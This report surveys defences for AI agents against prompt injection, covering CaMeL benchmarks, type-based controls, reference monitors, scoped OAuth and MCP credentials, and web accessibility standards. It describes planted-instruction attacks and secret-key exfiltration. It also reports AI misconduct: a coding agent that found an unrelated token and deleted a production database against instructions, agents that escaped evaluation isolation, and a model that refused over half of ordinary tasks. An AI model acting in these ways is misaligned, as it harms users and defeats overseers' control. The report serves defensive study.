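Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduce CaMeL's published results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the agent finished between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent of its tasks, depending on the area. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished only about half its tasks in three areas and 1.4 per cent in travel.

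Later reruns have been less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival. Developers of a competing system have little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, so the true gap may be smaller. Garby and colleagues also have their own system to promote, but they measured the effect of the policies separately from that of the fixed plan. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5.

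| Model | CaMeL's policies | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning on the policies reduced the number of solved tasks by nearly half and stopped the few attacks that were still getting through. These are rough estimates because there were only 16 different tasks, but they suggest that the fixed plan provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never require. That proportion is specific to the benchmark, though. An attacker who knows he can't change the plan will try to change the values in it, such as an account number, which the policies are meant to prevent.

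The fixed plan also means that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on 112 tasks from a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. In several runs, one agent asked another for readings from a particular machine or period, received readings from a different one, and carried on because its program had no code to handle the mismatch.

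CaMeL's measured benefit was small for the strongest models. Without CaMeL, attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. Some of Fable 5's resistance may have been refusal to do the task at all, since it turned down 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack. A company might reasonably decide from these figures alone that CaMeL isn't worth the lost tasks, but AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt, and adaptive attackers do much better against trained models. The case for CaMeL is that rewording a planted instruction cannot add a step to the plan, however many times the attacker tries.

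CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. For agents that control a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for 17 tasks, or $11.57 with an extra check that the screen shows what the agent expects.

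### Well-formed and wrong

A typed interface is a set of named operations that accept only inputs of a declared form. The bank's payment operation might require a positive amount, a currency from a fixed list and an eight-digit account number. If an agent mistakenly enters a sentence as the account number, the interface rejects the order.

Data types can also let the privileged model learn something about untrusted text without reading it. CaMeL's strict separation makes some jobs nearly impossible, since an agent can hardly fix a bug if its privileged model isn't allowed to know what the bug report contains. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass back only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list fixed in advance, none of which can contain an instruction. Their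 shopping agent reduces each customer review to a score for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. If a review contains an instruction to buy the product immediately, the privileged model still receives only the two scores. Attack success fell to zero in their three case studies, on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing.

Jacob and colleagues do not try to defend against false information, so a dishonest reviewer can still get a product rated ten out of ten. The same gap remains at the bank, where the account number on the baker's forged invoice has eight digits, just as the plumber's does. The payment is therefore correctly formatted but goes to the wrong person.

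Even a strict format can contain instructions if it allows text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to show a coding agent only the names of outside functions, limited to 30 characters each. He doubts that this limit is short enough, because an attacker could choose a name that reads like an instruction.

### Checking the program before it runs

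Types in a programming language can record where a value came from as well as what it looks like. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles a bibliography and must not invent entries. The agent writes its programs in Haskell, a language with unusually strict types. The operation that adds an entry accepts only values of a type called "trusted", which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter the entries as it likes, but if it writes an entry of its own, the type checker rejects the program before it runs, and the model has to try again.

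The baker's agent could use the same technique. Its payment operation could accept only an "approved payee", a type of value obtained by looking up the payee in a list she has confirmed. An account number copied from an email would have the wrong type, so the payment on the forged invoice would fail. The forger would then have to get his account onto the list, and her safety would depend on how carefully she or her bank checks new entries.

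Zhou and colleagues also let an agent look at its results and write a further program under the same restrictions, so it doesn't have to commit to one plan at the start. But Garby and colleagues point out that once the model in charge reads untrusted text, the types have to stop every attack, including those that a fixed plan would have stopped on its own. Strict policies can also still lower performance when types are used. Garby and colleagues report that policies reduced the Haskell system's score on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, while CaMeL scored 7.

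Odersky and colleagues had better results with the narrower aim of keeping secret files from leaking. Their system, TACIT, uses the language Scala and keeps the files in a sealed wrapper. An agent may write code that transforms the contents, but the type checker rejects any code that could print, save or send them. A separate, trusted model can summarise a secret document for the user, and the agent sees only a row of asterisks in place of the summary.

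They tested two models, each in 131 trials that combined planted instructions with users who asked for the secrets outright. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and the weaker MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the wrapper, neither leaked any, and both finished more of their legitimate tasks. Agents writing Scala did slightly better than agents using ordinary tool calls on a customer service benchmark, and slightly worse on a programming benchmark (41.7 against 43.3 per cent).

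The protection doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, so it would help a baker who doesn't know which model her agent uses. But someone has to mark the right files as secret. The protection also doesn't cover mistakes in the agent's work, outside programs the agent is allowed to launch, or information leaked through timing, as when code runs longer because a secret has a certain value.

### The model as an untrusted component

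*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the premise these designs share. It argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. Operating systems already treat programs this way, checking a program's permissions when it tries to open a file, however well it has behaved before. An agent needs a similar checkpoint, called a reference monitor, that compares every action with a written policy and that the agent cannot bypass.

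Christodorescu and colleagues support this with eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. They match each attack to the established security principles it violated. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have. They classify six as violations of least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Three bypassed checks that should have covered every request, two tampered with settings or memories that the system trusted, and two exploited the fallibility of human oversight.

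In one case, instructions hidden in a code file got Claude Code to read a secret key and send it to an outside server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. A rule that secret keys may never leave the machine by any route would have covered that command too.

The table is better evidence that these weaknesses exist than that the proposed defences would work. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, so they may not represent attacks in general. The analysis is also retrospective, as nobody built the missing defences and had him attack them. In several cases, Christodorescu and colleagues expect the defence to be incomplete. For instance, Copilot's defence could not rely on a full list of safe web addresses, because nobody can write one.

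### From a vague request to a formal policy

A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer only has to list its permissions once, but an agent's job changes with every request. Suppose the baker types, "Deal with this week's invoices, but don't pay anything that looks off." To enforce this, a reference monitor needs a policy that specifies accounts, amounts and dates, and "looks off" has no formal definition. The agent's builder could ask a model to translate her sentence into a policy, but the policy would be only as reliable as the model.

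Christodorescu and colleagues call this an open problem and divide it into parts. Words such as "sensitive" must be tied to specific things in the system. There must also be a way to check that the formal policy matches the sentence for every action the agent might take. Because sentences are ambiguous, an automatic check can only show that the two probably match. The translator also needs a known limit on how far its policies can stray from what the user meant, and it must update them as the task unfolds.

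Information-flow labels have a problem too, which researchers call label explosion. When a model reads five emails and writes a summary, nobody can yet tell which email influenced which sentence, so the summary has to carry all five labels. After a few such steps, every value carries every label, and the policy can no longer separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

One way to keep such a system usable is to allow exceptions that let an agent treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trustworthy for a stated purpose. Garby and colleagues built an agent that writes these exceptions into its program before it reads anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent solved 36 of the 48 banking attempts, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both were the same case, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow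 its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

This is the same problem as the baker's forged invoice. Forbidding the exception blocked the attack but also stopped the agent from paying legitimate bills that arrived the same way. CaMeL had failed on the same case, which its designers placed outside the attacks they set out to prevent. No label can distinguish a forged bill from a legitimate one here, because the user has asked the agent to trust the file.

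### Two objections

Christodorescu and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that robust models are enough, and that controls around them take engineering time and make agents slower and less useful. They accept that training and filters can greatly reduce successful attacks, and they want builders to use both. But they argue that a model is a poor safeguard on its own because it has to infer what an ambiguous request permits, and because a small change to its input can change what it does.

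Their point about ambiguity is weaker because, by their own account, the formal policy has to come from the same ambiguous request. The point does hold for rules that need no interpretation, such as never paying an account that isn't on an approved list. Their point about changed inputs has better support. For example, Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5.

The second objection is that a sufficiently capable model will escape any container by finding its flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the containment had violated well-known principles, so its failure does not show that containment that follows them must fail. They add that people can read, analyse and tighten an explicit policy. If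 a builder shortens the list of permitted actions and the enforcement works, everything previously prohibited remains prohibited. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, since it may fix one fault and introduce another.

This answers the claim that containment is impossible, but not the worry that companies will get it wrong. OpenAI had every reason to contain its own agents and failed. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that containment is hardest when it relies on large, general-purpose services, which can have undetected flaws in far more places. Their position is therefore most convincing for an agent with a few well-defined tools, like the baker's, and least convincing for one that can run any command and reach much of the internet.

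### Who does the work

Agent builders do most of the engineering work. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before seeing any results, so someone has to describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool they tested. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala, plus a few hundred for each of the customer service areas they tested. This is a modest expense for a software company, which can spread it over all its customers, but it protects only the agents that company builds. If her supplier doesn't do this work, the baker has only the model's training, whatever filters come with the model, and any limits her bank sets.

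CaMeL also requires users to specify and maintain its policies, as Debenedetti and colleagues conceded. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and admits he still struggles with Amazon's system for managing permissions. A baker will not write Python functions about her payees, so in practice the builder must supply defaults, and cautious defaults will interrupt her often. People who see too many approval requests start to agree to all of them, and the requests then no longer protect anyone.

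Users also lose functions. The paper that Willison discusses in *Design Patterns* sets out six ways to build safer agents, all of which deliberately limit what the agent can do. In the strictest, the agent can start an action but never sees the result, so it could open the baker's inbox for her but couldn't read it. A looser pattern fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything. That would stop a planted instruction from making the agent send her bank statements to a stranger. But if a customer wrote, "Same cake as last year, but please check the delivery address with my sister", the agent couldn't write to the sister unless that step was already on the list.

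## Credentials that limit what an agent can reach

Controls in an agent's software protect only the agents whose builders added them. The baker's bank can't inspect that software, but it can decide what the agent's key allows. If the key permits payments to five approved suppliers, the bank will refuse a payment to anyone else, whichever model wrote the order and whatever input led to it.

### From passwords to tokens

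The simplest way to give an agent authority is to share the user's password with it, or to let it work in a browser where the user is already logged in. The agent can then do everything the user can do, and the service can't easily tell which of them is acting.

An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues for programs to use. The owner can cancel it without changing her password. But many keys have no expiry date, and people often keep them in ordinary files, where any program that can read the file can use the key.

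OAuth, a widely used standard, lets one program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends her to a login page that the airline trusts, where she approves the request. The calendar then receives a token that records her approval, with an expiry time and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read itineraries". If the calendar tries to cancel a flight, the airline checks the token, finds no scope for cancellations and refuses.

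An agent can use the same kind of token. South and colleagues contrast two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user could type her card details into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the budget then holds only if the model follows that instruction. Or a booking service could store the card and enforce a spending limit itself.

South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on resources, such as files, databases and websites, because ordinary software can enforce these without interpreting anything. Tasks are harder to limit because someone must first turn the user's request into a formal policy. They propose that a model write the policy and the user approve it, so the user would still have to notice any mistakes.

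### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler ran on a shared computer and had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell it where to save debugging information, and one user gave it the name of a file in that directory that held the billing records. The compiler's permission let it overwrite the records, even though the user had no right to change them. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else induces to use its authority on their behalf.

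An agent that reads email can become a confused deputy whenever a stranger writes to it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The sender didn't need access to the company's files because Copilot already had it.

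Hardy's remedy was capabilities. To get debugging output, a user would have had to give the compiler the right to write to the chosen file. The user had no right to write to the billing records, so he couldn't have passed one on.

Narrow credentials can block actions a task doesn't need, but they can't remove dangers that come from permissions the task requires. Suppose a baker asks her agent to pay a plumber's invoice, and an attacker has planted an instruction to forward her bank statements. If the agent has only a token to read this week's mail and another to pay approved suppliers, the attack fails because neither token lets it send email. But if she asks the agent to email her statements to her accountant, it needs permission to read them and to send mail, and an attacker could misuse both.

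### Nine seconds

Agents can also misuse their authority without an attacker. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an accident on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When it ran into a problem with credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

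The agent needed a key to do this, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the production database, which customers relied on, in a single API call that took nine seconds. According to Crane, the agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

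The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

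Crane complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had narrower tokens, each limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token covered its whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it hard to see which one to choose. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Railway's narrower tokens restricted where a program could act, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do there. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps.

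This difference matters because the token had a legitimate job. Assuming that the domains belonged to the live service, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Token in the file | Could it manage the live domains? | Could it delete the production database? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account (the actual token) | Yes | Yes |
| Staging environment only | No | No, unless staging shared the same volume |
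| Production environment only | Yes | Probably |
| Read-only | No | No, but it might expose customer data |
| Domains only | Yes | No |

A staging-only token would have been enough for the agent's task, but PocketOS would still have needed a second token to manage live domains, and the agent might have found that instead. The exception about a shared volume comes from the agent, which said afterwards that it hadn't checked whether staging and production used the same one. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, so this remains uncertain.

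None of these tokens would have made the agent stop and ask about the original problem. It could still have deleted the staging data with a staging token, or searched the machine for a stronger key.

Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway has since extended this to its API. The change helps with any mistaken deletion, whether a person or an agent makes it and however broad the token's permissions. It would not help with a leak, because nobody can recall data that a stranger has already copied.

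Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, lets users choose which projects to expose and keeps tokens off the disk. But an agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong target, so he goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

If an agent might look for credentials that give it more access, its builder has to keep them out of its reach. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested how well four open-source agents protect credentials and resist other attacks. The best known is OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and can connect to their files, email and other accounts.

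The researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine, mostly with its recommended settings, and restored the machine to the same state before each test. They tried 16 attacks, some through messages to the agent and others through malicious add-ons. A separate program monitored the operating system to detect whether an attack had worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. The totals below leave out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.

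| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Attacker obtained stored credentials | Attacker got messages sent to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | 16 of 16 | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 of 16 | No | Yes |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 7 of 15 | No | Yes |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 of 12 | No | Yes |

Three of the four agents protected their stored credentials, but all four sent messages to people they should not have contacted and gave one user's data to another. The attacker didn't need to steal the credentials for the messaging account because he could get the agent to use them. Both failures are confused deputy problems, which hiding the credentials does not solve.

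Each of the four agents had some but not all of the protections that operating systems have used for decades. NemoClaw restricted network connections and kept credentials away from the agent. IronClaw ran some tools in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, and had a system of four broad permissions. None of the agents isolated its tools from one another, so a malicious weather tool could influence what the agent did next with the user's email. IronClaw's total was low partly because it lacked the features that four of the attacks targeted.

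The researchers chose attacks that would test the software around the model, and they mostly used one open model, Qwen 3.5. When they repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some had to be reworded. However, GPT-5.5 did not hand over another user's data within the researchers' budget. A better model may therefore stop some of these attacks, but the agents' own controls would not have stopped them.

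### Permissions that grow with the job

Agents often connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for linking models to tools and data. Its first version had no way to check who was connecting, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. The protocol's *Authorization* specification (July 2026) now sets out how an agent should request access over the web.

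1. The agent's software asks a tool server for a file without presenting a token. The server refuses and should name the scope required, such as permission to read files.
2. The software sends the user to a login page, where she approves that scope.
3. The software receives a token for that server alone. Other servers must reject it, so a malicious server can't collect the token and use it elsewhere.
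4. If the agent later needs to change a file, the server refuses again and names the extra scope. The software can then ask for a new token.

This process lets an agent start with few permissions and gain more only when its work requires them. But the process is optional, and tool servers running on the user's own machine may instead take their credentials from that machine's settings, which may include a key that grants broad access.

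If a server does not name the required scope in step 1, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to be short, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When a server makes this mistake, an agent that follows the specification can end up requesting every possible scope.

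Permissions can also accumulate, because the request in step 4 should include the scopes the agent has already requested. An agent that needed to change one file in the morning may still be able to change files in the afternoon, when it only has to read them. The rule prevents earlier tasks from failing, but it moves the agent away from least privilege.

The approval process can also create a confused deputy. Suppose an intermediary server connects many agents to the baker's mail provider under a single name. She approves the intermediary once, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser so that it can skip the approval screen next time. An attacker registers his own program with the intermediary and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the provider recognises the cookie and skips the screen, and the intermediary gives the attacker's program access to her mail. To prevent this, the intermediary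 must ask her to approve each program separately.

### Naming the user and the agent

If an agent uses the baker's own token, the bank's records attribute every payment to her. South's OpenID paper calls this impersonation and proposes delegation instead, in which the token names her as the person who granted the authority and the agent as the one using it. The bank could then let her add a new payee but refuse the same request from her agent, and its records would show which of them had acted.

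South and colleagues' earlier design uses three linked tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A service that trusts the issuer can check all three before it allows anything.

Limiting credentials is harder when an agent passes part of its job to another agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and one program connects directly to one service. When agents don't fit this pattern, developers tend to let them reuse the user's token or give them broad permanent keys. A safer system would narrow the permissions at each handover. If the baker's agent hired another agent to book a van, the second agent should be able to spend the van money but not read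 her mail.

South describes two ways for the first agent to do this. It can ask a central server for a narrower token, which adds a delay but makes access easier to cancel later. Or it can use a type of token that the holder can restrict without contacting anyone. This is faster, but if the baker then cancels the first agent's access, some services may keep accepting the tokens further down the chain for a while. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token as well as how long the token lasts, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in a few minutes. However, the PocketOS deletion needed only one call, so a limit on use would not have prevented it.

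The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how companies should apply identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project in February and invited comments until 2 April. The proposal received more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes the project as still planned. A demonstration could show companies how to use the standards together, but it would not compel any service to offer narrower tokens.

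### The price of narrow permissions

Services have to offer narrow credentials before customers can give them to agents. A mail provider, for example, must decide whether to separate permission to read mail from permission to send it, or access to one folder from access to another, then build those scopes and explain them. Railway's experience shows that offering a narrower token is not enough if customers can easily create a broad one by mistake.

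Administrators have to choose the permissions and keep them up to date. South and colleagues warn that formal policies can become long and complicated, and that each system may need its own. Companies must also remove agents they no longer use, as they remove former employees' accounts. A forgotten agent with a working key is a risk even if nobody runs it, because someone may find the key.

Limited credentials also burden users with requests for approval. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. This could require hundreds of API calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. Nobody could review each one, and South expects users to start approving requests automatically, a habit that would also weaken CaMeL. He offers no measurements of how quickly this happens. Pirch and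 colleagues raise the same concern, add that users tend to grant overly broad access, and compare this with the known difficulties of permissions on mobile phones.

Asking users for consent less often also has a drawback. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that servers request the permission an operation needs together with related ones that usually go with it, so that users see fewer requests. The agent then holds some permissions it may never use.

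A better arrangement is to set firm limits in advance and require approval only for exceptions. Suppose the baker pays 20 bills a month, 19 of them to approved suppliers. If her bank lets the agent pay those up to a fixed amount, she has to review one payment a month instead of 20. The agent would also need her approval to pay the plumber's forged invoice, because its account number isn't on the approved list. She would still have to check the number with the plumber, but she is more likely to do so if such requests are rare. The agent could send the request to her phone, with the payee and the amount, and do other work while it waits.

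Large companies can avoid many of these questions. Descope, a company that sells login software, describes an official MCP extension that lets administrators decide which agents may reach which servers on behalf of which employees, so the employees see no approval screens. This moves these decisions to people better placed to judge the risks, if the company has such people. The baker has no IT department, so she depends on the defaults her agent's builder and her bank choose.

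She has even less protection at a service that offers no suitable tokens. Her agent may be able to use the website through a browser where she has logged in, but it then bypasses every scope on the service's API. South notes that the service can hardly distinguish the agent's clicks from hers. Unless the website treats some actions differently, she must either trust the agent with her whole account or do the job herself.

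## Web accessibility standards

A bank can narrow an agent's credentials by changing one system. Most websites don't issue such credentials, so making them safer for agents would mean persuading millions of owners to change their pages. Campaigners for disabled people have sought a similar change for more than 25 years, because many pages don't work with the software disabled people use, and their campaign is the longest test of whether such a change is possible.

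The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999. The guidelines now set testable requirements at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually adopt AA. According to the HTTP Archive, which tracks the technology that websites use, AA requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, and 3 to 1 for large text. Images also need text descriptions, users must be able to do with a keyboard whatever they can do with a mouse, and software must be able to read the name and role of every control.

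The last two requirements matter most to people who use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted people mostly used a mouse, while the blind and low-vision people mostly used a keyboard and generally needed more steps, because someone using a screen reader has to move through a page piece by piece or jump between its headings.

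### A button that is only a box

A screen reader relies on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that the browser builds from its HTML. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide from Google, Kulikowski and More explain that the tree reduces a page to the roles, names and states of its elements. It leaves out colours and layout. An entry might record that an element is a checkbox, is named "Gift wrap" and is ticked.

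Suppose the baker buys flour from a wholesaler whose website has an orange "Place order" button. The programmer made it from a `div`, HTML's plain box:

`<div class="orange" onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</div>`

It looks like a button, and clicking it with a mouse sends the order. But the accessibility tree contains only the words "Place order", with no role. The Tab key, which moves from one control to the next, skips the box. A blind customer may hear the words without learning that they do anything, and she can't press them from the keyboard. The repair takes one word:

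`<button class="orange" onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</button>`

The tree now lists a button named "Place order". Users can reach it with the Tab key and press it with Enter or the space bar. With the right styling, it looks the same as before.

The programmer could instead keep the box and add `role="button"` and `tabindex="0"`. The role comes from ARIA, a set of attributes that describe elements to assistive software. The two attributes put a button in the tree and let the Tab key reach it, but the programmer still has to write the code that responds to Enter and the space bar. Without it, the screen reader announces a button that keyboard users can't press.

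### A million home pages

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, has surveyed the home pages of the million most popular websites every year since 2019. Its software, WAVE, loads each page and checks it for errors that very probably break the guidelines at level A or AA.

In 2019, 97.8 per cent of the pages had at least one such error. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) compiles yearly figures showing that the share peaked at 98.1 per cent in 2020, fell to 94.8 per cent in 2025 and rose to 95.9 per cent in 2026. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the last year.

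Measures of web accessibility have moved up and down without much overall progress. The share of failing pages rose in 2020, and WebAIM (2024) found 13.6 per cent more errors per page than a year earlier. Improvement was therefore less steady than the web consultancy Agiledrop suggests in *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), which calls the latest decline a clear reversal after six years of steady improvement.

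The average home page also grew, from 1,257 elements in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026 (Cutmore, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*). Errors per hundred elements therefore fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.9, but users still encounter more errors per page.

Almost all the errors are of six simple kinds. The shares below come from WebAIM (2025).

| Error | Share of home pages | For a screen reader user | For an agent that reads the tree |
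|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | No effect, though it hinders people with weak sight | No effect |
| Image without a description | 55.5% | Can't tell what the picture shows | Same, unless it also looks at the picture |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | Has to guess what to type | Has to guess what to type |
| Link without text | 45.4% | Can't tell where it leads | May find a clue in the address |
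| Button without text | 29.6% | Can't tell what it does | Can't tell what it does |
| No language declared | 15.8% | May hear the wrong pronunciation | Little effect |

Low contrast accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page, but it does not affect an agent that reads the accessibility tree. The headline failure rate therefore overstates how poorly the web is built for such agents. Unlabelled fields and buttons, which do affect them, became slightly more common in the years before the 2025 survey.

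The survey also covers only home pages, and the baker's trouble is more likely to start at the checkout. Even a page with no detected errors may be unusable. Van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, note that conventional automated tools detect only a limited subset of violations and that many requirements need a human auditor. *AccessGuru* (2025) identifies violations that depend on meaning as a particular weakness of these tools. A program can detect that a photograph of a wedding cake has no description, but it can't easily tell that the description "birthday cake" is wrong.

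### Fourteen years to a rule, then another delay

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids discrimination by state and local governments and by businesses open to the public, but it does not mention websites. The Department of Justice began work on web rules for both groups in 2010, split the work in two in 2015, withdrew both parts in 2017 and reopened the part on governments in 2023. Its final rule (Department of Justice, 2024) required state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, while businesses still had only the general duty not to discriminate.

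The Department of Justice estimated that the rule would affect 109,893 websites belonging to 91,489 public bodies. These bodies would spend $16.9 billion in the first three years and about $2 billion a year after that. Repairing the main websites accounts for $9 billion of the initial cost, or roughly $82,000 per site. University and college course materials account for another $5.5 billion. For nearly every type of government body, the estimated yearly cost was less than 1 per cent of revenue.

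The department estimated that costs would average $3.3 to $3.5 billion a year over ten years, and benefits $5.0 to $5.2 billion. Nearly half of the benefits go to people without a relevant disability, because clearer pages save everyone time. But the estimate depends on savings of only about 20 cents per visit across 22.8 billion visits a year. If visitors saved about 40 per cent less time than the department assumed, the measured benefits would no longer cover the costs. The department did not assign a dollar value to equality or dignity, which it considered central to the rule.

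Four days before the deadline, *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it from 24 April 2026 to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more. Smaller governments now have until 26 April 2028. The department said it had overestimated governments' staffing and the available technology, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It was also concerned about lawsuits, because private citizens can sue under this part of the act and recover their legal fees.

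The department calculated that the delay would save $2.8 billion over ten years but said it could not quantify the lost benefits. Its earlier analysis had valued those benefits at $5.3 billion a year once the rule was in full effect. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2026) objected that the decision focused on public bodies' difficulties and ignored the act's purpose of protecting civil rights. The department may still propose substantive changes to the rule. In November, North Country Now's *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears* (2026) presented a study in which Clym, a company that sells compliance software, still treated the 2027 date as firm.

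The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It reaches much further into business, covering services such as online shops and consumer banking, but exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. WebAIM's 2026 scan rules out a rapid improvement across the web, but it is weak evidence about the act's effect because it took place only eight months after the act began to apply and covered sites worldwide.

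### Law, lawsuits or better tools

The difference between kinds of sites is the clearest sign that legal duties matter. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages with American .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors, against 51 for the whole sample and 71.2 for shopping sites. US federal agencies have had a binding accessibility standard since 2001. But government sites differ from shops in other ways too, such as carrying little advertising, and pages with almost any of the popular advertising systems had more errors than average.

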